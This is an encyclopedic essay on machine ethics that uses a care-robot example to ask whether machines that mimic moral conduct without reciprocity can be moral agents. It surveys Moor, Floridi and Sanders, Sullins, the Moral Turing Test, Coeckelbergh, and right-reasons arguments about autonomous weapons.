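# Quasi-morality in autonomous machines: moral behaviour without reciprocity

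## The question and its terms

Quasi-morality is behaviour that outwardly matches moral conduct, in a being that does not take part in reciprocal moral relations. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies whether machines can act morally and how engineers might build ones that do. It matters most where machines take over work that people used to do for one another, such as nursing. Such a machine can say things that sound like promises and apologies, but philosophers disagree about whether it can owe anyone anything or be responsible for what it does. They also disagree about whether a machine that can do neither could still be a moral agent.

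A care robot in a nursing home tells a resident it will return at four. It comes late, finds she has fallen, calls for help and says it is sorry. What, if anything, did the robot owe her?

If a nurse had done the same, she would have broken a promise. The resident could ask her why she was late, and resent a poor answer or accept a good one. The robot said and did the same things, but its "I will return at four" may have been no more of a promise than the time on a station departure board, which is wrong when the train runs late but isn't a broken promise.

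*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), describes the care robots of that time: machines that lift patients or carry supplies, robotic arms that help people eat, and Paro, a robot seal that keeps patients company. Müller counts them as care robots only in a behavioural sense, because they perform tasks in places of care without caring about anyone. A robot that pretended to care would deceive its patient, which he finds problematic unless the benefit is large enough. But a nurse who feels nothing for a resident still has a duty to visit her, so a robot's indifference does not by itself show that it has no duties to its patients.

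### Agents, patients and responsibility

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong as its own, and which can be subject to moral obligations. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and to which moral agents can therefore owe something. The cognitive scientist Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), calls them producers and consumers of moral action, and he separates them by the direction in which obligation runs. A producer has obligations to the moral community; the community has obligations to a consumer. (Torrance files both under "moral agent". Here the word covers producers only.)

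It is harder to say what a being needs in order to be an agent. Much of the literature starts from an answer by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, which the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes. For Himma, a moral agent is an agent that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) draws on Himma to set out what he calls the standard account. On that account, an agent must have a mental state, such as a desire or an intention, that leads to the act, so a cat can be an agent but a plant cannot. Moral agency also requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, both of which presuppose consciousness. Coeckelbergh reports that most people also accept that others can hold a moral agent accountable for what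 it does. He criticises the standard account, chiefly because nobody can check whether another being meets its conditions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone morally responsible for their behaviour is roughly to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to see the behaviour as arising, in the right way, from their having and using these. Moral responsibility therefore takes more than causing an outcome. The 2021 version of the entry gives the example of young children, who cause many kinds of outcomes without meeting the conditions for moral responsibility.

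Aristotle separated two questions about praise and blame, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He first asked what kind of being is open to them, and answered that it must be capable of decision, which he understood as a desire that results from deliberation and expresses the agent's conception of what is good. He then asked when such a being deserves praise or blame for a particular act. For example, a nurse delayed by a jammed lift is still a moral agent, but she is probably not to blame for being late.

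Something can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Torrance gives the example of chickens, since people may have duties towards them even though chickens have no duties in return. Müller makes the same point about simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices.

The opposite case is more contentious. Torrance imagines battlefield robots that decide to kill enemy combatants without consulting a human commander. They might be morally responsible for those decisions, as human soldiers are, yet have no conscious experience, so that nobody could owe them any care. Müller reports the more common view, which Kantian ethics shares, that every agent is also a patient. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that some people may take even basic forms of agency to be sufficient for patienthood. Anyone who holds that view has to say that Torrance's robot soldiers either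 are owed something or are not agents.

The nursing home resident is undoubtedly a moral patient, so whether the robot owed her a visit at four depends on whether it is a moral agent. Whether she owes it thanks for calling help depends instead on whether it is a moral patient. In a reciprocal relation, each side can owe the other something and hold the other to it, so both must be agents and patients.

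### Moor's four grades

Agency might also come in degrees. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, and writers on machine ethics still use his scheme. He presented it again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and restated it for general readers in 2009. The care robot can be placed on this scale.

| Grade | What it takes | Moor's examples | The care robot |
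|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Actions with good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intends them | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time; robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders | Yes. Its lateness may have left her on the floor for longer, and its call brought help |
| Implicit ethical agent | Ethical considerations, usually safety, that designers have built in | Cockpit alarms that warn of the ground or of another aircraft; cash machines that pay out the right sum | Yes, if the call for help is a fixed response to detecting a fall |
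| Explicit ethical agent | The ability to identify ethical information in varied situations, decide what to do, and work out conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act | Only if it weighed something, such as whether to leave another resident in distress in order to be on time |
| Full ethical agent | Ethical judgement over a wide range of situations, together with consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will | Normal adult humans | Nothing in the story shows it |

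So the robot is at least an ethical-impact agent and very probably an implicit ethical agent. Whether it is also an explicit one depends on how it decides what to do, which the resident cannot see. A robot with only a timer, a fall detector and a recorded apology would behave the same way that afternoon as one that compared two residents' claims and judged that one had to wait.

Moor's wording on this point changes. In 2007 he writes that an explicit agent will "have, or at least act as if it had," general principles of conduct, and he allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he drops the "as if" and writes simply that such an agent has the principles. An observer could classify a robot under the 2007 wording by watching it for long enough, but the 2009 wording would require knowing how the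 robot produces its behaviour.

Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents because he thought full agents too remote a target and implicit ones too modest. He also called explicit ethical robots futuristic, but that was well before language models could argue a moral case on request. To the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics, he replied that a chess program has no consciousness either and plays chess well, because it gets the information it needs and processes it properly. The comparison works for making good decisions but is weaker for promises. Whether a chess move is good depends on the position on the board, whereas the robot, if it really promised the visit at four, owed it to a particular woman who could complain if it did not happen.

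Moor considers what happens to such complaints. He writes that robots without full agency would have no rights, and that people could hold them causally responsible, then repair or reprogram them to act better in future. On this approach, the resident's complaint is in effect a fault report. It may lead to a more punctual robot, but the robot does not owe her an explanation or an apology.

Some critics reject the lower grades of Moor's scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends the view, which Moor had tried to refute, that only full ethical agents are agents at all. On this view, cash machines and care robots do not belong on the scale. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) points out that Moor grades ethical agents without defining what an ethical agent or patient is. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the categories still capture what matters for regulation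 now that the European Union has its AI Act.

The scale has a different limitation for the present question, which is that each grade describes what an agent causes or has inside it, but not its relation to anyone else. The scale can account for the robot's persuasive justification for being late, since Moor would count this as evidence of competence, but not for whether the resident was entitled to that justification.

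### The word "quasi-moral"

The vocabulary developed within about two years. In 2009 Coeckelbergh wrote of the "(quasi)moral" dimension of people's dealings with animals and machines. He observed that people treat dogs and cats as if they had a will of their own, and will treat humanlike robots similarly. He coined "virtual responsibility" for the responsibility people ascribe to another being because of how it appears to them, and he thought that only virtual blame should follow from it. The same year Torrance argued that even if robots can never be genuine producers of moral action, people will need a "paraethics" for them, a set of "quasi-moral expectations" about how robots treat us and themselves and how we treat them.

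In 2010 Coeckelbergh wrote of "quasi-moral robots". He granted that current robots lacked the consciousness and feelings that emotions seem to require, and he worried that a robot that only followed rules would be dangerous in the way a psychopath is. But he suggested that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality also relies on such appearances.

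That definition is based on appearance and does not mention owing. The test of reciprocity comes from theories of obligation and accountability. P. F. Strawson, for instance, connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that, if Strawson is right, only persons are proper recipients of those attitudes. "Quasi-morality" as defined at the outset combines the outward match with moral conduct, taken from Coeckelbergh, with the missing reciprocity, taken from the theorists of obligation. Coeckelbergh did not define the word that way, and it has no settled usage. Bernd Stahl's related term "quasi-responsibility" means responsibility that people ascribe to a computer because doing so serves a social purpose, without claiming that the computer is an agent.

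A definition of this kind cannot show that any particular machine fits it. If the care robot turned out to be able to owe the resident something and to have a claim on her in return, it would not be quasi-moral.

### The central argument

The case against counting such machines as moral agents runs as follows.

1. A genuine moral agent must be able to stand in reciprocal moral relations.
2. A machine that only mimics moral conduct cannot stand in such relations.
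3. So a machine that only mimics moral conduct is not a genuine moral agent, however well it behaves.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The wording of both premises matters. Premise 1 requires an ability, so a castaway with nobody to owe anything to is still a moral agent. She could make and keep a promise if someone rowed ashore.

Premise 2 depends mostly on what "only mimics" means. If the phrase means by definition that the machine lacks reciprocal relations, the premise is trivially true, and the dispute moves to whether the care robot only mimics. The phrase could instead mean that the machine reproduces the outward pattern of promising and apologising without whatever understanding or concern lies behind these acts in people. Premise 2 then claims that nothing that works this way can owe or be owed anything. The second reading is more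 useful because it makes the premise a claim that opponents can deny.

The closest argument in recent work is probably that of *Beyond Personhood* (2024). It considers what it calls the mechanistic view, which defines agency by the actions an agent can take in the world. Even on this undemanding view, the paper argues, an agent is a moral agent if and only if others can hold it responsible. It concludes that AI systems fail this test and so are not moral agents. But being open to blame is only half of reciprocity, because the central argument also requires the agent to be able to make claims of its own. A philosopher could well accept that moral agents must be accountable without accepting this further requirement.

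Torrance's robot soldiers show why one might reject premise 1. If a being could owe people protection while nobody owed it anything, the premise would be false as stated. A defender of the argument could deny that the soldiers owe anything, or could make the weaker claim that an agent must be answerable to others. The weaker claim would still count against the care robot if the resident cannot hold it to its word, but the argument would no longer be about full reciprocity.

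This report first examines rival tests of moral agency. If behaving well or acting for the right reasons were enough to make the robot a moral agent, its inability to owe or be owed would not matter. If agency requires feeling, the robot may fail for a reason unrelated to reciprocity. The report then examines what reciprocity means, since the word also covers exchanging favours, which machines can do easily. After that, it covers each premise separately, followed by what the resident stands to lose if the argument is sound and who should answer to her for the missed appointment.

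## Judging moral agency by behaviour

The most direct way to reject premise 1 of the central argument is to say that moral agency depends on what a being does. On this view, a machine that can act well or badly is a moral agent, whether or not anyone could owe it something in return. The view has practical appeal because the resident in the nursing home can observe what a robot or a nurse does, but not whether either intends to keep a promise.

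The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders gave the view its best-known form. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi later reworked the argument, with more examples, in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start from the way an observer describes a system. A level of abstraction is the set of features that the observer considers for some purpose, ignoring the rest. A doctor may describe a care-home resident by her pulse and temperature, while the home's accountant describes her by her fees. Floridi and Sanders hold that something is an agent only at a given level of abstraction. Floridi compares this with Alan Turing's treatment of machine intelligence in 1950. Turing chose a setting,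 a conversation through a computer interface, and asked what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent, without trying to define intelligence itself.

At the chosen level, an agent has to meet three criteria:

- **Interactivity.** The agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The agent can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability.** Its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

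Floridi shows how much depends on the level of abstraction with the example of Menace, a device that Donald Michie described in 1961 and that learns to play noughts and crosses. Menace consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made from the box for that position. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win. Over many games the losing moves disappear, until Menace cannot lose.

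Someone who watches one game sees Menace respond and choose but cannot see it learn, so at that level it is not adaptable and not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. But an observer who can also see the beads finds only a fixed procedure for adding and removing them, and at that level Menace is again not an agent. Floridi thinks the tournament level is appropriate for most modern software, because its users cannot read the code.

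The same goes for the care robot. If it learns over several weeks that the lifts are slow at mealtimes and starts its rounds earlier, it is an agent for the resident but not for an engineer with full access to its program. This is odd if anything moral follows from being an agent, since the resident's claim to a visit at four surely doesn't depend on whether she has read the code.

Floridi answers that people choose levels for reasons, which can be better or worse. For moral agency, the right level must be one at which an ordinary human being counts as a moral agent. He also warns against ruling out a machine just because somebody can trace its behaviour to its design. By that standard, neuroscience might one day show that humans had never been moral agents either.

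The warning is a good reply to anyone who thinks a programmed thing cannot be an agent simply because it is programmed. It does less to justify the level Floridi picks. Alice would also count as a moral agent at a more demanding level, such as one that included her ability to justify herself to the people she lets down. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between human moral agents and computers.

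### Good, evil and accountability

Floridi holds that an agent is a moral agent if it is also capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. (He analyses evil as "metaphysical entropy", roughly the damage or destruction of things considered as information, but readers can follow the argument by thinking of ordinary harm and benefit.) His test case is a hospital with two carers, H and W. Both record a patient's condition, make decisions about her and revise their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, and an observer limited to the three criteria cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who counts one as a moral agent must count both.

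Floridi and Sanders describe morality as a threshold. The observer sets a limit on some of the features that the chosen level includes. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the limit, and evil if any action violates it. They find this most informative for software, where the features are numerical. For the care robot, one feature could be how many minutes late it arrives, with a limit of fifteen. A robot that arrived forty minutes late once would then be evil, even after a thousand punctual visits, and so would a nurse with the same record. Hardly anyone would call that nurse evil, so the word must be a technical term. A more forgiving observer could measure average lateness over a month instead. But somebody has to choose the feature and the limit, and defining morality as a threshold does not settle whether the robot owed the resident a visit within fifteen minutes of the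 scheduled time.

The last step separates accountability from responsibility. On this account, a machine can be accountable as a source of good or evil without being responsible for it. Floridi compares this to parents, who may bear some responsibility for how their adult son behaves but will not go to prison if he turns out to be a serial killer. Engineers are likewise responsible for how they design a machine, but may not be accountable for what it later does.

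Accountability in Floridi's sense is much weaker than the usual kind, which means that others can legitimately make demands of a person, blame them and ask them to justify what they did. The murderer in Floridi's example is accountable in the usual sense, because a court can require him to answer for what he did. Calling the care robot accountable in Floridi's sense means only that the late visit came from it. The example therefore makes the machine's position look more like the son's than it is.

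Kenneth Himma, whose definition of a moral agent much of the literature adopts, treats "accountable" and "morally responsible" as the same thing in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. He writes that having moral duties means that moral standards should guide one's behaviour and that others should evaluate it by those standards. On his account, anything subject to those standards is responsible under them. If Himma is right, a machine that is not responsible for its behaviour has no duties.

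Floridi answers several objections to leaving out the mind. One is that machines have no goals. He replies that many already show goal-directed behaviour, so adding goals to the criteria would not separate H from W. Another is that a moral agent must intend what it does. He answers that nobody has reliable access to another being's intentions, and that whether H and W mean to play "the moral game" matters only later, when people ask who is responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could count humans as moral agents even if they were zombies with no inner life. A third objection is that machines are not free. He replies that they are free in the sense of being non-deterministic, which is enough for his purposes.

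The appeal to consequentialism shows that an observer can evaluate what a mindless being brings about, but not that the being ought to have done something else. An earthquake can also reduce well-being, but it falls outside Floridi's class of moral agents because it does not meet the three criteria. None of these criteria is itself a moral capacity, so he needs some further reason why the ability to learn should give a harmful thing a moral standing it would otherwise lack.

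### Do the criteria admit too much?

One of Floridi's examples of an agent is an email filter that learns which messages its user wants. If it hides an email from a hospital about a test result, it has done harm, and by his definition it is a moral agent. Animals and companies are also moral agents at a suitable level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders call this larger class of moral agents the "cost" of their approach, but think the approach is worth it.

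Their reason is that much harm now arises from many people, organisations and programs acting on one another, without any single person intending it. Floridi argues that a theory that admits only individual humans, or groups reducible to them, as agents cannot analyse such cases properly. A missed hospital letter might result from the filter, the hospital's booking system and a clerk's typing error together, and an investigator who looked only for a guilty person might never find out what went wrong.

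The investigator may not need to call the filter a moral agent, however. Instead of attributing moral agency to artefacts, Brey (2014) proposes a "structural ethics" that studies whole networks of people and things, and he calls the components with moral implications "moral factors". The filter can be a moral factor in the missed appointment, and the investigator can examine and fix it without suggesting that it did wrong. This seems to keep most of what Floridi and Sanders wanted without the claim that the filter is a moral agent.

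Coeckelbergh objects that lowering the threshold for moral agency gives up the intuition that humans have a special relation to morality. He also doubts that the new criteria escape the human point of view, as Floridi and Sanders intend them to, because people decide what counts as a system and where one system ends and another begins. People do make those decisions, but they make them in chemistry too, and this does not show that the criteria are wrong.

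The larger difficulty is that Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" to mean a possible source of good or evil, whereas in the central argument it means a being that can have obligations. Their agent is close to the lowest of Moor's grades, with learning added. The care robot could easily be an agent in their sense and still owe the resident nothing, so their theory does not refute premise 1. To refute it, they would have to show that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough for a being to have obligations.

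### Sullins and the duties of a robot nurse

The philosopher John Sullins builds on their position and requires something closer to obligation. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) asks whether a nurse's moral rights and duties would carry over to a robot that did the same job. He argues that such a situation can be a real moral one, and that a robot does not have to be a person to be a moral agent. The alternatives he considers are that people are fooled by the robot's humanlike appearance or clever programming, or that the situation is "pseudo-moral" because the robot lacks something that a full moral agent has.

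He compared robots with guide dogs. Humans bred dogs for human purposes, so he was willing to call them a technology, yet people praise a good guide dog as well as its trainer. He did not think any robot of his time or the near future would match a guide dog's mental abilities, but he thought some robots already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

For Sullins, a robot is a moral agent if the answer to three questions is yes:

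1. Is it significantly autonomous? He means this in the engineer's sense, that no other agent or user directly controls it. A remote-controlled robot fails because its operator does the thinking.
2. Is its behaviour intentional? It is enough if the behaviour is so complex that observers have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. Is it in a position of responsibility? Observers must be able to make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

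Sullins does not require consciousness or free will for moral agency. Selmer Bringsjord argues that robots can never be moral agents because they do only what their programs make them do. His laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a bad one. Adding randomness would have made PERI less predictable but would not have given it a choice. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape what people choose, so Bringsjord's standard of freedom may exclude humans as well as PERI.

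The simple care robot, with a timer, a fall detector and a recorded apology, fails the third condition because the timer is enough to explain its visits. A better candidate would notice at ten to four that it would be late and send someone else to look in on the resident. It would explain afterwards and perhaps stay longer the next day. An observer might well find that this behaviour made sense only if the robot "believed" it had a duty to her. Sullins allows the belief to be merely apparent, provided that it affects how the robot deals with moral problems. He wrote that such a machine would be quite an achievement and did not yet exist. Until one does, he would treat lesser robots rather like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators.

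The third condition, responsibility, makes the test relational again. A robot alone on an island could have autonomy and intention, but responsibility to someone requires another party. As Sullins words it, that party must be a moral agent. This is too narrow for a nursing home, where nurses have duties to residents with advanced dementia, some of whom may no longer be moral agents. His own example of a robot that believes it must care for its patients suggests that he would not want to exclude these residents.

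Sullins also says that robots that meet all three conditions will have moral rights as well as responsibilities. If so, they can both owe and be owed, and he does not need to reject premise 1. He could agree that moral agents stand in reciprocal relations but deny premise 2 by saying that some robots would stand in them too, despite having only apparent beliefs.

His argument lacks a step from seeming to have a duty to having one. Even if the best explanation of the robot's conduct is that it believes it owes the resident a visit, that explanation would work equally well if the belief were false. A man who mistakenly thinks he borrowed ten pounds from a friend will behave like a debtor, and his belief explains his behaviour, but he owes nothing.

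### The Moral Turing Test

Sullins leaves observers to decide when only a duty would explain a robot's behaviour. A test could make that judgement depend less on the observer. In Turing's test, a judge converses with a hidden partner through a screen and tries to tell whether it is a machine. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this method to ethical knowledge and decision-making as the Moral Turing Test.

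A care home could test a robot's moral agency by having judges put the same questions to the robot and a nurse without knowing which is which. The judges might ask whether to leave a frightened resident in order to keep an appointment with another, or whether it is acceptable to let a confused man go on believing that his late wife will visit. The robot passes if the judges pick it out no more often than they would by guessing.

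Passing shows that the robot's answers resemble a nurse's, not that they are good. A robot might fail because it was recognisably more patient and consistent than any human, while one that had learned human excuses might do well. The home could avoid this by asking the judges which partner gave the worse answers. A robot would then not be penalised for being better than the nurse, though the standard would still depend on how good that nurse's answers were. The home would also have to test conduct separately, since a robot that talks well about promises may not keep them. Judges could, for instance, compare records of what the robot and the nurse did on the ward, with all clues to their identity removed.

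Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the Moral Turing Test*, argue that no test of this kind is sufficient for evaluating an autonomous system ethically. They prefer verification, in which designers make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent how it reaches decisions from norms. For the care robot, that might mean a record showing that it had a commitment at 4:00, that another resident called in distress at 3:55, and that a rule put distress ahead of punctuality. An inspector could then check that the rule caused the delay. A robot that made up the rule afterwards as an excuse would get the same mark on the Moral Turing Test as one that followed it.

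Verification is better for a regulator or care home that wants to know how a robot will behave. It is harder to apply to systems that have learned their behaviour from examples, because they contain no list of norms for an inspector to read. It also does not settle whether a robot is a moral agent, since an inspector could verify every rule in it and still not know whether it has any obligations to the people in its care.

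Many people who build machines that behave morally are content to leave open whether the machines are moral agents, or to say they are not. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen argues that care robots should be able to reason about each patient's values, because a robot that cannot work out that an elderly person needs company may leave her isolated. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of his co-authors, want machines that make ethical decisions and act on them, whether or not the machines are moral agents. They say these machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and they count this as an advantage.

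Bernd Stahl used the Moral Turing Test to make a different objection, arguing that moral judgement requires understanding meaning and that computers process data without understanding what the data mean. A defender of the test can ask how anyone would show that a machine lacked this understanding if it answered every question as someone who had it would. The dispute continues. Einar Duenger Bohn published *The Moral Turing Test: A Defense*, Diane Proudfoot contrasted the moral test with Turing's own in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

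Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, have made the objection more pressing. They can discuss a broken promise fluently, so they are natural candidates for the conversational form of the test. If readers compared unlabelled moral advice from a language model and a professional ethicist, and mostly preferred the model's, that would count against the view that a machine cannot produce moral reasoning that people respect. But the readers might simply like the model's tone or longer answers. Their preference would not show that the advice was right, or how the model would behave if it were running the care robot and had to choose between two residents.

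A better experiment would vary the cases. The experimenter could swap the residents' names, or describe them in a different order, and check that the answer stayed the same. Then she could change only one detail that matters, such as which resident has fallen, and check that the answer changed. She should include situations unlikely to appear in the model's training text. A model that merely repeated familiar answers would probably get some of these cases wrong, so consistent success would be good evidence that it responds to what matters morally. It would not be evidence that the model owes anybody anything, since a person can be an excellent judge of whether others have broken their promises without having promised anything herself.

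### The argument from appearances

Coeckelbergh argued in 2009 that people who demand evidence of what lies behind a machine's behaviour expect more of machines than they expect of one another.

1. People never verify one another's mental states before treating one another as moral agents.
2. Moral practice, including praise and blame, relies instead on how others appear and behave.
3. If appearances justify people in holding one another responsible, they can justify holding a machine responsible to the extent that it appears the same.
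4. So a machine that convincingly appeared to be a moral agent would have virtual moral agency, and people would be right to hold it virtually responsible.

The third step is mostly implicit in Coeckelbergh, but the conclusion depends on it. Because the agency is only virtual, he can remain agnostic about what goes on inside the machine. He criticises Floridi and Sanders for assuming, as their opponents do, that philosophers can find this out.

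Coeckelbergh's main evidence for the second step is the criminal court. Judges and juries ask whether the accused acted freely, but nobody can inspect the accused's will at the moment of the crime. So they reconstruct the scene, consider the accused's history with the victim and imagine themselves in the position of each. Coeckelbergh points out that they can do this well or badly, so his view allows some ascriptions of responsibility to be better than others. He thought that neither the robots of 2009 nor pets appeared to be moral agents, and that until some machine did, people should blame the designers and users of machines.

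He also compares moral life with the theatre, where a good actor appears to have the character's desires and nobody asks whether he really has them. The comparison helps to explain what "virtual" means, but it also shows how limited virtual responsibility is. The audience may hate Macbeth for murdering Duncan, but nobody holds the actor responsible for a murder after the play. If the robot's responsibility is like Macbeth's, the resident may respond to its apology as if it were real, but she has no claim on the robot afterwards.

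A nurse who fakes remorse is a harder test. Suppose that for years she has apologised warmly whenever she was late, and then a colleague finds messages in which she mocks the residents and says she apologises only to keep her job. The residents would think less of her from then on, and they would also decide that she had never been sorry and that her apologies were worthless even when they accepted them. If only appearance mattered, those apologies would have been good until somebody found the messages.

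Coeckelbergh could reply that the messages are further appearances. The residents have compared a fuller picture of the nurse with a less complete one, as a court does when new evidence arrives, without looking into her mind. This is a fair defence of the second step as a claim about evidence, but it does not show that appearance is what the residents care about. They treat the apologies and the messages as evidence of whether she was sorry, and they change their minds about the past because they think they had misjudged this.

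The nurse remains a moral agent after this discovery, though. She still owed the residents her visits, and they can now also blame her for deceiving them. So faking concern is compatible with being a moral agent, and evidence that the care robot has no concern for the resident would not, on its own, show that the robot isn't a moral agent.

Suppose the resident instead discovered that the "nurse" was a lifelike puppet that someone in another building operated by remote control. She might have resented it for months, but she would now stop blaming it and want to know who had been operating it. The puppet could have behaved on the ward in exactly the same way as the nurse who faked. The difference is in how the behaviour came about, and in practice people care about that once they learn of it.

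This also casts doubt on the third step. When one person apologises to another, they have similar bodies and upbringings, so it is reasonable to suppose that similar behaviour has similar causes. The care robot's apology may have a different cause. Its designers may have set out to make it sound sorry, and Coeckelbergh says that producing the appearance of agency is the designer's task. The more directly they aimed at that appearance, the less the resident can infer from it about anything else in the robot. Unlike a puppet, an autonomous care robot has no operator to whom she could simply transfer her complaint. But to know whether it resembles the nurse in the way that matters, she would have to know something about why it does what it does.

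## Doing the right thing and doing it for moral reasons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. Honesty is good for business, so his prices alone are no reason to think he is honest on principle. If he charges fairly only for profit, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

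The care robot raises the same doubt. When it finds the resident on the floor and calls for help, it does what a nurse ought to do, but perhaps only because a fall detector triggered the call. Moor relied on Kant's contrast when he wrote that robots might one day act from ethical principles as well as according to them. Someone who thinks the ability to act from ethical principles is enough for moral agency will reject premise 1 of the central argument, because a being could have that ability without reciprocal relations with anybody.

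### Moral worth

The shopkeeper does nothing wrong. The child pays a fair price and has no complaint, whatever the shopkeeper's motive. But the shopkeeper's honesty lacks moral worth, which is the credit an agent earns for a right action and depends on why the agent did it.

Kant's view that only action from duty has moral worth seems too strict. Most people would give credit to a nurse who sits with a frightened resident simply because he is frightened, without thinking of duty at all.

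Julia Markovits's 2010 account of moral worth explains why. On her view, an action has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons match the reasons that make the action right. The resident's fear both makes it right to sit with him and moves the nurse to do so. The shopkeeper's reasons do not match, because the child's claim to a fair price makes his conduct right, but he acts for the sake of his takings.

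Nomy Arpaly defends a similar view, and her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong, because everyone around him has taught him that it is theft. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit anyway, because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. She also thinks an agent deserves more credit the more deeply he cares, which shows partly in how much it would take to stop him.

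Huck acted on a moral reason he could not have stated, whereas a language model might be able to list every relevant reason without acting on any of them.

### The right-reasons argument against autonomous weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this idea in 2015 to weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. They supposed, for the sake of argument, that such weapons might one day make decisions as good as a human soldier's. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs their case as starting from the standard that soldiers should be able to appreciate moral reasons, respond to them and act for them.

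1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill a person in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. To act for a reason, a thing must take it to be a reason, which requires something like a belief or holding the consideration in mind.
4. An autonomous weapon has no such attitudes, so it cannot act for the right reasons.
5. So there is a moral objection to deploying it, even if it kills only people whom a good soldier would have killed.

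Purves and his colleagues allow that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) presents their conclusion as the stronger claim that deploying the weapons is impermissible, and rejects their argument as unsound.

Moral worth alone cannot support premise 1. The shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, but nobody thinks he should close his shop. The argument needs the stronger claim that a killer's motives affect whether the killing, or the decision to send that killer, is acceptable.

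Purves and his colleagues support the stronger claim with the example of a racist soldier. He enlists because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but he fights in a just war and fires only at lawful targets. Many people would object to sending him. One explanation is that he might eventually break the law, but some unease remains even if his commander knows he won't. That unease fits the view in just war theory, which goes back to Augustine, that a soldier needs the right intention.

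However, the racist has a bad motive, while the weapon has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to object to the argument. Real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, so it may be better to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. Preferring soldiers because of their reasons would be justified only if the soldiers were ideal.

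The weapon is more like a soldier who is indifferent to moral reasons and follows the rules of engagement as he would the rules of chess. Purves and his colleagues think that people should also be uneasy about this soldier, and about a policy of recruiting many like him. They may be right, but this unease is hard to separate from fear of what he would do in situations the rules don't cover. The same fear about a weapon would be an objection to its reliability, which their argument was supposed to set aside.

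An ordinary landmine, which nobody expects to have motives, explodes under soldiers and children alike. Suppose engineers build one that can tell them apart and spares the child. By premise 2, the new mine decides whom to kill, so the objection applies to it and not to the old one. Purves and his colleagues accept this consequence and reply that protecting civilians may outweigh the objection. Their position is consistent, but it implies that the ability to spare children makes the new mine worse in one respect. Either mine would kill the soldier, and it is hard to see what the soldier could find worse about the new one.

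Perhaps the commander who laid the mine makes the decision, and the commander's reasons are the ones that count. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* criticises the argument on other grounds but rejects this reply to it. The rejection has some merit, because a commander may have an excellent reason to attack an enemy position but no reason to kill the particular man whom the weapon later selects. But a gunner who shells a trench does not know whom the shell will kill either, and nobody concludes that the shell should have had a reason.

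So premise 2 needs a sense of "decides" that applies to the weapon but not to the shell. The more the weapon's selection of targets resembles a decision, in which it weighs evidence and compares alternatives, the more we need to ask why it cannot respond to reasons.

### Different standards for machines

Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that if a robot is not a moral agent, the standards for people may not apply to it at all. Many people believe that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing one innocent person to save two, are wrong even when they would have slightly better results. If rules against such acts bind only moral agents, they do not bind robots, and it would be best for robots to do whatever has the best results, even though people should not always do so.

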